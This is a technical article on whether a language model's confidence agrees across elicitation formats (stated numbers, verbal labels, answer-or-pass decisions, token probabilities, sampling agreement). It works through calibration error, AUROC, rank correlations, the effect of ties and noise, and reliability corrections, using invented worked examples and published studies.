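# Measuring whether a language model's confidence agrees across elicitation formats

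## Confidence formats and what it means for two of them to agree

A language model's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, so researchers try to attach a confidence to each answer, meaning an estimate of how likely it is to be right. A system with good estimates can use them to decide which answers to show, which to send to a person for checking, and which to withhold.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways. They can ask the model for a number or a word such as "likely", or let it choose between answering and passing. They can also ask nothing extra and look up the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, or ask the same question ten times and count how often the same answer comes back. Each of these methods is an *elicitation format*. Numbers and words together make up *stated confidence*, since the model writes them out; many papers call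 it "verbalized confidence".

All of these readings concern the chance that the answer is right. If a model's stated confidence changes with the form of the question, it is hard to interpret it as a report of one underlying uncertainty.

At least in small models, confidence changes with the format used to elicit it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) the same questions and had them express confidence as a 0–100 number, as a choice among five labels, and as a decision to answer or pass. Of the 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. On those same questions, the models passed 26.8% of the time, under a scoring rule that makes passing sensible only when confidence is below two thirds.

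Both formats can be informative despite such a mismatch. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than a recalibrated score built from token probabilities. But in all four models tested, stated confidence still helped predict, independently of that score, which questions the model would decline.

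### One question in each format

A model asked "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" might correctly answer "1869". The confidence readings below are invented, but the methods for obtaining them come from published work.

To get a numerical confidence, the experimenter asks the model to state one. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) begins "State your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100" and explains that 0 means almost no chance of being right, 70 means moderate confidence and 100 means total certainty. The scale and wording vary. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) includes prompts for the same quantity on scales of 0 to 1, 0% to 100% and 0 to 10, and prompts that replace "probability" with "confidence". In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) collect the answer and its probability in one reply in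 some runs, and ask for the probability in a second turn in others.

Tian and colleagues elicit confidence in words by having the model pick from a fixed list of expressions that runs from "Almost certain" down to "Almost no chance". If the model picks "Likely", a reader cannot tell whether that means 65% or 85%, because the list orders the expressions but doesn't give them values. Comparing the expression with a number requires a *mapping function*, a rule that turns words into numbers. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead let the model hedge in its own words ("probably", "might") and have a second model score the hedging.

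The answer-or-pass format yields a decision from which one has to infer a confidence. Ghosh and colleagues state the payoffs in the prompt: +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one, 0 for a pass. A model that gives its answer a probability *p* of being right expects *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points from answering, and this is above zero only if *p* exceeds two thirds. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the general rule. If an error costs *L* points, answering pays when confidence exceeds

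$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 3 thus sets the threshold at 75%, as does the equivalent offer of 75% credit for passing. (The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) If the model answers "1869" under the +1/−2/0 rule, we infer that its confidence is above 67%. A single decision gives only this bound, but testing several thresholds narrows the range. If a model answers at 50% and 75% but passes at 90%, we infer that its confidence is between 75% and 90%.

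This assumes that the model applies the payoffs, which it may not. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of passes from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points, whereas a model that followed the rule would pass at least as often. Model size may matter, since Kalai and colleagues saw four large commercial models, including GPT-5, pass more often as the threshold rose. At 75% and 90%, though, all four still scored worse than a model that always passes. So a pass is decent evidence of low confidence only in models shown to respond to the threshold, and Moon's models responded mostly to the wording.

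A *token score* requires no extra question. Suppose the model wrote "1869" as two tokens and gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.72. Longer answers get lower products simply for being longer, so Tao and colleagues take the geometric mean over the *n* tokens instead:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

For "1869", that is √0.72, or about 0.85. The two scores differ by 13 points only because they are calculated differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists both among the token scores in use, along with the probability of a single token, so the description "token probability" is incomplete without a formula.

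In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out a deeper difficulty. A token probability measures how likely the model is to use a particular wording, not how confident it is in the claim. A model may be sure of the year and still split its probability between "1869" and "It opened in 1869", so each wording gets a low score. One way around this is to show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability of the token "True". Researchers usually call this P(True). It is also a token probability, but it scores a verdict on the answer rather than the answer itself.

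The last format is *sampling agreement*, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. If seven of ten samples give 1869, the confidence score is 0.7. Tian and colleagues draw ten samples, so their scores move in steps of 0.1. They use another language model to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing, and return the most common answer. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, distinguish uncertainty about a question from confidence in a particular answer. Some sampling methods measure how unstable the model is on a question, while the answer being evaluated often comes from a separate run. A stated number applies to one particular answer. Comparing two scores therefore requires that both describe the same answer, which Lin and colleagues ensured by holding the model's answers fixed.

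### Order, numbers and correctness

So the answer "1869" has a stated 90, a "likely", a decision to answer, a token score of 0.72 or 0.85 and a sampling agreement of 0.7. Whether these agree depends on what one asks of them, and one question about a canal is too little to go on. Over a set of questions, "do the formats agree?" turns into three separate inquiries:

- Do the two formats order the questions alike, with the same answers near the top and the same ones near the bottom?
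- Do they give the same numbers?
- Do they stand in the same relation to correctness, so that a given reading goes with the same accuracy in both, and both separate right answers from wrong ones equally well?

The answer to any of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no, which is why Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report association, distance and calibration separately for their 30 models in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. Very small examples are enough to show that the answers can differ.

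Suppose one format gives two answers confidences of 90 and 60, and another gives them 50 and 20. Both formats rank the answers in the same order, but their confidences differ by 40 points on each answer. They also differ in how confidence relates to correctness, because their average confidences are 75 and 35, and the accuracy of the two answers cannot match both.

Suppose one of two answers is right and the other is wrong. One format gives the right answer a confidence of 81 and the wrong answer 79, while the other format gives them 79 and 81. The formats rank the answers in opposite order, even though their readings for each answer differ by only two points, which most people would call close agreement. Anyone who keeps only the more confident answer will therefore keep the right one under the first format and the wrong one under the second.

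Two formats can also relate to correctness in the same way while giving different readings for the same answers. Suppose answers A, B and C are right and D is wrong. One format gives 100 to A and B and 50 to C and D. The other gives 100 to B and C and 50 to A and D. In both formats the answers at 100 are always right and the answers at 50 are right half the time, so any measure that compares readings with correctness one format at a time gives both the same score. But A gets 100 in the first format and 50 in the second, and C gets 50 in the first and 100 in the second. This case deserves the most attention because a good deal of the literature compares formats by scoring each against correctness and setting the scores side by side. Equal scores are not evidence that the formats agree about any particular question.

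### Calibration and discrimination

The relation to correctness has two parts. Both require a *correctness label* for each answer, a mark of right or wrong.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct if the confidence is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues use an older example from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast probability.

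The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of bins, |*B*<sub>m</sub>| is the number of answers in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Zero is the best possible value. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width and put a value on a boundary in the lower bin.

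*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the scale. Its common measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a plot, but one can compute the quantity by counting pairs. Match every right answer with every wrong one. Score 1 for a pair if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two tie, and 0 otherwise, then divide the total by the number of pairs:

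$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{(\text{pairs with the right answer higher}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{tied pairs})}{(\text{right answers}) \times (\text{wrong answers})}$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is what random confidence would give. (The "AUC" in the tables of Tian and colleagues is a different quantity, the area under a curve of accuracy against *coverage*, the share of questions a system answers when it withholds its least confident answers.)

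AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all leaves it unchanged but can change ECE a great deal. A perfect ECE, however, doesn't imply a good AUROC. Tian and colleagues note that a system which guesses at random between two options and always states 50% has a perfect ECE, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all its confidence values are tied. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% also has no calibration error.

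Milder versions occur in real data. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. Stated confidence, taken from the five labels and recalibrated, had an ECE of 0.037, better than the 0.070 for sampling agreement. But sampling agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy varies from one confidence level to the next. Stated confidence had a low ECE because its values stayed near the overall accuracy. Tao and colleagues likewise found, across 80 models, that good calibration does not guarantee good ranking.

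### Ten questions

The following invented data set is small enough to check every measure by hand. A model answers ten questions, getting Q1 to Q6 right and Q7 to Q10 wrong. It states its confidence in each answer twice, once as a number and once as a word.

| Question | Answer | Number format | Word format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | right | 95 | about even |
| Q2 | right | 95 | likely |
| Q3 | right | 95 | likely |
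| Q4 | right | 90 | almost certain |
| Q5 | right | 90 | almost certain |
| Q6 | right | 80 | almost certain |
| Q7 | wrong | 95 | about even |
| Q8 | wrong | 90 | about even |
| Q9 | wrong | 80 | likely |
| Q10 | wrong | 80 | almost certain |

Q1 has the highest numerical confidence but the lowest verbal confidence, and Q6 and Q10 have the reverse. How much such mismatches matter depends on the measure of agreement.

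In the number format the average confidence is 89 and the accuracy is 60%. Only three values occur, and with ten bins of equal width each value falls into a bin of its own:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.14 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.29, which equals the difference between average confidence (89%) and accuracy (60%) because the model is overconfident in every bin. If the model had been underconfident in one bin, the ECE would have been larger than that difference.

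AUROC compares each of the 6 right answers with each of the 4 wrong ones, which gives 24 pairs. A pair scores 1 point if the right answer has the higher confidence and 0.5 if the two tie. Q1, Q2 and Q3 each tie with Q7 and rank above the other three wrong answers, for 3.5 points each. Q4 and Q5 each rank below Q7, tie with Q8 and rank above Q9 and Q10, for 2.5 points each. Q6 ranks below Q7 and Q8 and ties with Q9 and Q10, for 1 point. The total is 10.5 + 5 + 1 = 16.5, and 16.5/24 is 0.69. The stated confidences are far too high, but they still track accuracy, which falls from 75% at a stated confidence of 95 to 33% at 80.

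The word column has no average and no ECE as it stands, because "likely" is not yet a number.

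## Rank correlation across questions

Confidence phrases have an order, with "almost certain" above "likely" and "likely" above "about even", and a rank correlation needs only that order. It compares how two formats rank the same questions and gives a value from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no association. Subtracting 30 points from every stated number would leave the result unchanged, because only the order of the numbers matters. The result also doesn't depend on which answers are right.

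Researchers use several versions of it. On data with many repeated values, which is what language models produce, the versions can differ a lot.

### Counting pairs

Ten questions form 45 pairs. Q2 ranks above Q8 in both the numeric format (95 against 90) and the verbal format ("likely" against "about even"), so that pair is *concordant*. Q1 ranks above Q6 in the numeric format (95 against 80) but below it in the verbal format ("about even" against "almost certain"), so that pair is *discordant*. A pair is a tie if both questions have the same value in either format.

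The ten-question table has 4 concordant pairs and 21 discordant ones. Of the other 20 pairs, 8 tie only in the number format, 8 only in the word format, and 4 in both.

Three measures start from the number of concordant pairs *C* minus the number of discordant pairs *D*, here 4 − 21 = −17, and differ only in what they divide it by. Kendall's tau-a divides by all the pairs:

$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{-17}{45} = -0.38$$

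Goodman and Kruskal's gamma throws the ties away and divides by the pairs that remain:

$$\gamma = \frac{C-D}{C+D} = \frac{-17}{25} = -0.68$$

Kendall's tau-b lies between the two. It counts the pairs that each format separates, and divides by the geometric mean of the two counts. With *T*<sub>N</sub> for the pairs tied only in the numbers and *T*<sub>W</sub> for those tied only in the words,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_N)(C+D+T_W)}} = \frac{-17}{\sqrt{33 \times 33}} = -0.52$$

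Spearman's rho works with ranks instead of pairs. One ranks the questions from lowest to highest in each format and lets tied questions share the average of the ranks they occupy. The three questions at 80 occupy ranks 1 to 3, so each gets 2. The three at 90 get 5 and the four at 95 get 8.5. In the word format "about even" gets 2, "likely" 5 and "almost certain" 8.5. Rho is then the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the two sets of ranks, *r* and *s*:

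$$\rho = \frac{\sum (r_i-\bar r)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum (r_i-\bar r)^2 \, \sum (s_i-\bar s)^2}} = \frac{-44.5}{73.5} = -0.61$$

All four measures are negative, meaning that the words tend to reverse the order of the numbers, but their values range from −0.38 to −0.68. Two further cases show how much of this spread comes from the treatment of ties. The first compares the number column with itself. The second keeps the same words but changes the model's stated number to 95 for every question except Q10, which gets 80.

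| Measure | Treatment of ties | Ten questions | Numbers against themselves | 95 for all but Q10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | stay in the total, add nothing | −0.38 | 0.73 | −0.13 |
| Tau-b | leave the count for the format in which they tie | −0.52 | 1 | −0.35 |
| Rho | share an average rank | −0.61 | 1 | −0.37 |
| Gamma | drop out | −0.68 | 1 | −1 |

Tau-a is a poor measure of agreement for coarse scales because ties lower it. It gives the number format a correlation of only 0.73 with itself, since 12 of the 45 pairs are ties. Gamma ignores ties, so it can overstate a correlation when few pairs remain. In the last column, only the nine pairs that include Q10 differ in their numbers. Three of those tie in the words and the other six are discordant, so one low number is enough to make gamma −1, a perfect reversal. Reports of gamma should therefore include the number of pairs it is based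 on.

Gamma is still useful where the format itself forces the ties. An answer-or-pass decision has only two values, so at least about half of all pairs must tie. If a model passes on exactly the questions with its lowest token scores, the two formats agree as much as a two-valued decision allows, and gamma is 1. But if the token scores have no ties and the model passes on a share *p* of many questions, rho can't exceed √(3*p*(1 − *p*)). This limit is 0.87 when the model passes half the time and 0.52 when it passes on a tenth of the questions. In the second case, a rho of 0.5 is close to the maximum, though it would be a middling result for two fine-grained scales.

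### A formula that assumes no ties

Textbooks often give a shorter formula for rho, in which *d* is the difference between a question's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

*Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) and *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) both give this version of the formula. On the ten questions, the squared rank differences add up to 236, so the formula gives 1 − 1,416/990, or −0.43, compared with −0.61 from the full calculation.

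The shortcut is exact only when no two questions share a value. It treats the ranks as the whole numbers from 1 to 10, whose squared deviations from their average add up to 82.5. Ties bring the ranks closer together, so in the example the squared deviations add up to 73.5 in each format.

The error can be much larger. If a model states 95 for all ten questions, it hasn't ranked them, and rho is undefined because the full formula divides zero by zero. But with every question sharing the rank of 5.5, the shortcut formula returns exactly 0.5, a moderate positive correlation, against any format without ties. The result is the same whatever the other format's order and however many questions there are.

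Neither paper is likely to have made this mistake. Standard statistical software computes rho with the full formula, and both papers report many values near zero, which the shortcut would probably have raised. But anyone who applies the printed formula to stated confidence will get wrong numbers.

### Why ties are the normal case

Models use few of the 101 values on a confidence scale from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) prompted six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for an integer confidence on questions from three benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The models used between 15 and 28 distinct values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of questions, and GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42.1%.

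These shares imply a minimum number of ties. If 68.4% of replies have the same value, about 47% of all pairs (0.684 squared) tie at that value alone. Even for LLaMA-4-Maverick, whose replies cluster least, more than a fifth of all pairs tie at one of the three most common values.

Small models' stated confidences cluster more. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, 91.7% of their numerical confidences were 95 or higher. Across more than 500 questions, two models never stated a confidence below 50. Token scores explained almost none of the variation in stated confidence, but that variation was very small.

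A rank correlation depends on how much the confidence readings vary from question to question, as well as on how closely the formats match. If all the questions are easy, or one format pushes every answer to the top of its scale, small differences and noise determine the order and the correlation drops. Statisticians call this problem *restricted range*. The same two formats could correlate well on a set that mixes easy and hard questions, so a rank correlation describes the formats only on the questions tested.

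The few lower values can still carry information. In Cacioli's data, the number format separated right answers from wrong ones slightly to moderately better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.68 depending on the model. Each question's confidence, averaged over the seven models, correlated at 0.50 with the question's difficulty. The scores therefore preserve some of the ranking of questions, but a single reply from one model shows little of it.

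Before any further analysis, Cacioli classes a format as degenerate if it yields fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95% of its readings fall on one side of 50. A check like this should come before any rank correlation. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also warns that Spearman's rho can mislead when many of one variable's values are identical, and examines the distribution before using rho.

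Asking for confidence in words would remove the tendency to write 95, but it can cause a different failure. When Cacioli asked for one of ten verbal classes instead of a number, accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models, although models had scored 59% to 76% with the number format. Because the verbal prompt disrupted the answers themselves, a rank correlation between the two formats would compare confidence in mostly correct answers with confidence in mostly wrong ones.

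### Contradiction or ceiling in the Qwen study

The study of five small Qwen2.5 models by Ghosh and colleagues tested directly whether a number, a label and an answer-or-pass decision order questions alike. It crossed the five models with six sets of 500 questions:

- questions from PopQA about the most popular subjects
- questions from PopQA about the least popular subjects
- SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions
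- GSM8K
- the easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems
- the harder levels of MATH

Each format produced 15,000 readings. Under a criterion fixed before the experiment, stated confidence would count as a stable property of the model if every pair of formats reached a Spearman correlation of at least 0.60.

| Pair of formats | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
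| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

No pair came close. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that stated confidence depends on the elicitation format and isn't a stable measurement of the model.

This could mean that the formats disagree about which questions are hard, or that the number format barely orders the questions at all. The second explanation would limit how high the correlation could be. The models stated 90 or higher on 13,121 questions and passed on 26.8% of them. Even if they had passed on all 1,879 questions with a lower number, the best case for agreement, the correlation between stating 90 or higher and choosing to answer would be 0.50, short of the required 0.60. Differences among the values between 90 and 100 might have raised the correlation somewhat, but the number format had very little room to meet the criterion.

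A ceiling pulls a correlation towards zero but can't by itself make it negative, and the 95% interval for the number and answer-or-pass pair runs from −0.111 to −0.030. This slight reversal need not exist within any one model, because the figure covers the whole grid, and a model that both states high numbers and passes often could produce it. The clustering of the numbers also can't explain the third result, the correlation of 0.247 between labels and decisions, since that pair doesn't involve numbers. That correlation is low even for a two-valued format. One of the five models, the 7B base model, used essentially two of the five labels, which probably lowered it. The decisions may have lowered it too, since Moon's small models passed mostly according to the wording of the prompt.

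The ceiling therefore probably accounts for much of the two correlations that involve numbers. The study establishes that these models give no common order of confidence across formats, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that their order in one format conflicts with their order in another.

The Qwen models are all small. *Look It Up* (2025) compares two wordings of a 0-to-1 confidence request on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, over 100 questions, and reports Pearson correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, computed on the confidence values rather than their ranks. This is a much easier test because both wordings ask for the same kind of number. Still, it shows that large models can reproduce their confidence when the request changes a little, so the near-zero values from Qwen may not be typical of all models.

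### Stated confidence and token scores

In an early study, Kumar and colleagues compared stated confidence with token scores. They gave multiple-choice questions from five data sets to OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations and to two small open models. The token score was the probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the options' probabilities added up to 1. To get the stated confidence, they used a second prompt that attributed the answer to "a language model" and offered six labels from "very certain" to "very uncertain".

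Kumar and colleagues found an average Spearman correlation of 0.42 for GPT-4, with a range of 0.35 to 0.47 across the five data sets. The original GPT-3's correlations were within 0.04 of zero, while those of a later version trained on human feedback were between 0.25 and 0.40. They suggested that this training may have caused the rise. These models are long out of date, but the study made Spearman's rho a common way to compare the two formats, and Marashian and colleagues explicitly adopted it.

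Marashian and colleagues had the open models Aya23 and Llama3-70B translate from English into five languages. They devised five ways to obtain a stated confidence for the parts of a translation, such as a number or a label for each word. They correlated each with two internal measures of confidence, the token's probability and the entropy of the model's choice at that point (how widely the probability is spread over alternatives). The correlations ran from −0.14 to 0.19, yet stated and internal confidence were about equally poor at finding the errors that human annotators had marked.

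Part of the gap is expected, since token probabilities also reflect the choice between synonyms. The stated numbers were also coarse. All were multiples of 0.1, and 97% of Aya23's ratings of single words were multiples of 0.2.

The unit matters even more when comparing these results with those on questions, because the correlation here is computed over tokens. It measures whether the two formats give low confidence to the same words. They could differ on this even if they agreed perfectly about which sentences were wrong, so a rho of 0.15 over tokens and a rho of 0.42 over questions don't measure "alignment" on the same scale.

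### The limit set by noise

A model that samples its output may state a confidence of 90 on one run and 80 on the next. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's stated certainty varied more as they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. This noise changes the order of the questions, so two formats that would agree perfectly when averaged over many runs can show only a modest correlation in single runs.

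Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904. It requires the *reliability* of each format, the share of the differences between questions that would come back on a new run. If τ² is the variance of the questions' average readings (no relation to Kendall's tau) and σ² is the variance of the noise around them, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

To estimate it, the experimenter repeats each format on the same questions and answers. In the simplest case, the correlation between two runs of one format is its reliability. The correction divides the observed correlation between formats *X* and *Y* by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

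$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_X \times \text{rel}_Y}}$$

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.42 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. The corrected correlation is then 0.42/√(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.65.

The denominator also sets a ceiling on the observed correlation. With these reliabilities, two formats in perfect underlying agreement would show a correlation of about 0.65, which matches the corrected value only by coincidence. Sampling error can push an observed correlation above the ceiling, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes for a similar limit. With the same reliabilities, meeting a criterion of 0.60 for the observed correlation would require an underlying correlation of 0.93.

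Averaging more runs per format raises the ceiling on the correlation. If a single run has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of *K* runs a reliability of *Kr*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*). With four runs per format, reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 rise to 0.90 and 0.86, and the ceiling rises from 0.65 to 0.88. The reliabilities used in the correction must refer to the same number of runs as the correlation. Using the reliabilities of four-run averages to correct a correlation between single runs makes the correction too small.

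Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, list the assumptions behind the correction. The noise must average out to zero for every question, no run may shift all the questions at once, and the errors in the two formats must be independent. The errors are not independent if the model gives its number and its word in the same reply, because a chance thought in that reply can raise or lower both. This shared noise inflates the observed correlation, and dividing it by the reliabilities inflates it further. Taking the two readings from separate runs avoids the problem. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the correction to Spearman correlations and notes that it is exact for Pearson's correlation but only approximate for ranks.

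The correction also fails when a reliability is close to zero. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how difficult images are for a neural network, within each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes the corrected correlation had an absolute value greater than 1, which is impossible for a correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. They recommend correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which keeps the result bounded.

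Stated confidence is prone to this failure because crowding scores near the top of the scale also lowers reliability. Suppose a format's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points between questions and 5 points between runs. Its reliability is 225/250, or 0.90. If the model crowds its answers near the top, so that the standard deviation between questions is only 3 points, the same noise lowers reliability to 9/34, or 0.26. Repeated scores may still look almost identical. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) describes a model that scored the risk level of 57 interactions twice and gave the same score 88% of the time, with a reliability of only 0.16. Near-constant scores would produce this pattern, and no correction can recover a ranking of the questions that the scores don't contain.

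### What is known about repeat readings

The correction requires exact repeats of the same confidence request for the same answer, which studies of confidence seldom collect. Most test a reworded request instead. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held the answers fixed. They had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash state the probability of being right for 99 trivia answers, then asked again with a paraphrase and with a reversed question about the probability of being wrong. The values changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. These average changes don't measure reliability, because when most answers have confidence values near the top of the scale, a shift of 0.05 can rearrange a large part of the order or none of it.

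*Calibration Is Not Enough* measures the two sources of change separately. Its robustness score for stated confidence, where higher is more stable, was 0.986 when only the wording of the original question prompt varied and 0.913 when the confidence prompt varied. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate themselves on confidence and on other qualities such as effort and ability. They report that the ratings of these other qualities held up when a verbal scale replaced the scale from 1 to 10. That is more encouraging than the Qwen results, but it concerns judgments related to confidence, not confidence itself.

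Studies of other kinds of judgment have repeated identical prompts, and the reliability of the answers varies widely. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) repeated a survey 20 times on each of 31 models and reported the intraclass correlation, which estimates reliability by comparing the spread between respondents with the spread between repeats. It ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for several models including GPT-5.4, with a median of 0.87. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) used the older GPT-4o-mini to rate 11,513 papers three times, and the average Spearman correlation between runs was only 0.363. If stated confidence were that noisy, two formats that agreed perfectly apart from the noise would correlate at about 0.36. If it were as reliable as the median survey model, they would correlate at about 0.87. This difference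 is large enough to change the interpretation of nearly every correlation in this section.

Running the model at temperature 0 makes repeats more alike, but a reliability measured that way doesn't apply to a system that runs at 0.7. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated essay scores, depending on the model, to the sampling temperature. Some variation can remain even at 0 because of hardware rounding and unannounced model updates, so *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) still recommends repeating the measurement.

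Researchers also have to choose what counts as a repeat. Li and Ni propose treating a feature of the set-up as noise if the reported result doesn't name it, and as a separate condition if it does. By this rule, a study that reports on "numerical confidence" in general, rather than for one prompt, should vary the wording between runs. This will usually give a lower reliability than exact repetition, and so a larger correction. The elicitation format has to stay a separate condition because the study is measuring whether it matters.

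### Can a fixed threshold mark "consistent"?

Ghosh and colleagues fixed their criterion of 0.60 in advance, so they couldn't choose one to suit the results, but they don't derive the number from anything. General conventions don't provide a criterion either. The study of paper ratings cites bands in which a reliability below 0.5 is poor and one from 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, while *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites a convention in which everything below 0.60 is "poor to moderate". Both conventions concern the reliability of a single instrument, and a correlation between two different formats will normally be lower than the reliability of either format.

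Statistical significance is no substitute. It shows only that a correlation differs from zero, and with 15,000 readings per format even −0.069 does.

No fixed threshold suits every pair of formats, because the highest correlation a pair can reach depends on ties, the range of the questions and noise. A threshold of 0.60 is lenient for two detailed, reliable scales on a varied set of questions, but it is impossible to meet when comparing a token score with a decision to pass that the model makes a tenth of the time.

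A better standard for agreement between formats is how well each format agrees with itself when repeated. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) used this standard for labels of offensive language and hate speech. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets three times under each of 12 task designs. Median kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.91 between repeats of the same design and 0.76 between different designs. The gap is evidence that the design matters, whether or not 0.76 is high in itself. The equivalent for confidence would be to repeat each format, correlate the repeats, and test whether the correlation between formats falls below the maximum that the correlations between repeats allow.

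A fixed threshold makes more sense when it is based on a specific use. Someone who plans to switch formats for selecting which answers humans review can work out how many of the selected answers could change before the switch becomes unacceptable, and set the threshold accordingly. That threshold applies only to that use.

Because repeats are missing for the Qwen models, the observed correlation of 0.247 could reflect a wide range of underlying correlations. The underlying correlation would be 0.60, which equals the criterion, if the labels and the answer-or-pass decisions each had a reliability of 0.41, but 0.27 if each had a reliability of 0.9.

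## Distance between the numbers

A rank correlation can't detect that one format gives confidences 30 points higher than another. That gap matters to anyone who acts on the numbers themselves. Suppose a company has people check every answer with a confidence below 80. If it switches to a format that gives lower numbers, more answers will need checking, even if both formats rank the answers identically.

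Distance measures compare the two readings of each answer directly, so both formats must use the same scale. The words in the ten-question example have no numbers yet, so suppose the second format is instead sampling agreement, expressed as a percentage over ten samples per question.

| Question | Answer | Number | Sampling agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | right | 95 | 100 | −5 |
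| Q2 | right | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Q3 | right | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| Q4 | right | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| Q5 | right | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Q6 | right | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Q7 | wrong | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Q8 | wrong | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Q9 | wrong | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Q10 | wrong | 80 | 40 | 40 |

### Average differences and limits of agreement

The *mean signed difference* is the average of the last column, 15 points. It equals the gap between the two formats' averages, 89 and 74, and shows which format runs higher. Positive and negative differences cancel in it, so two formats that differ by 20 points on every question, half the time in each direction, would have a mean signed difference of zero. The *mean absolute difference* drops the minus signs before averaging and comes to 18 points:

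$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-y_i) = 15 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|x_i-y_i| = 18$$

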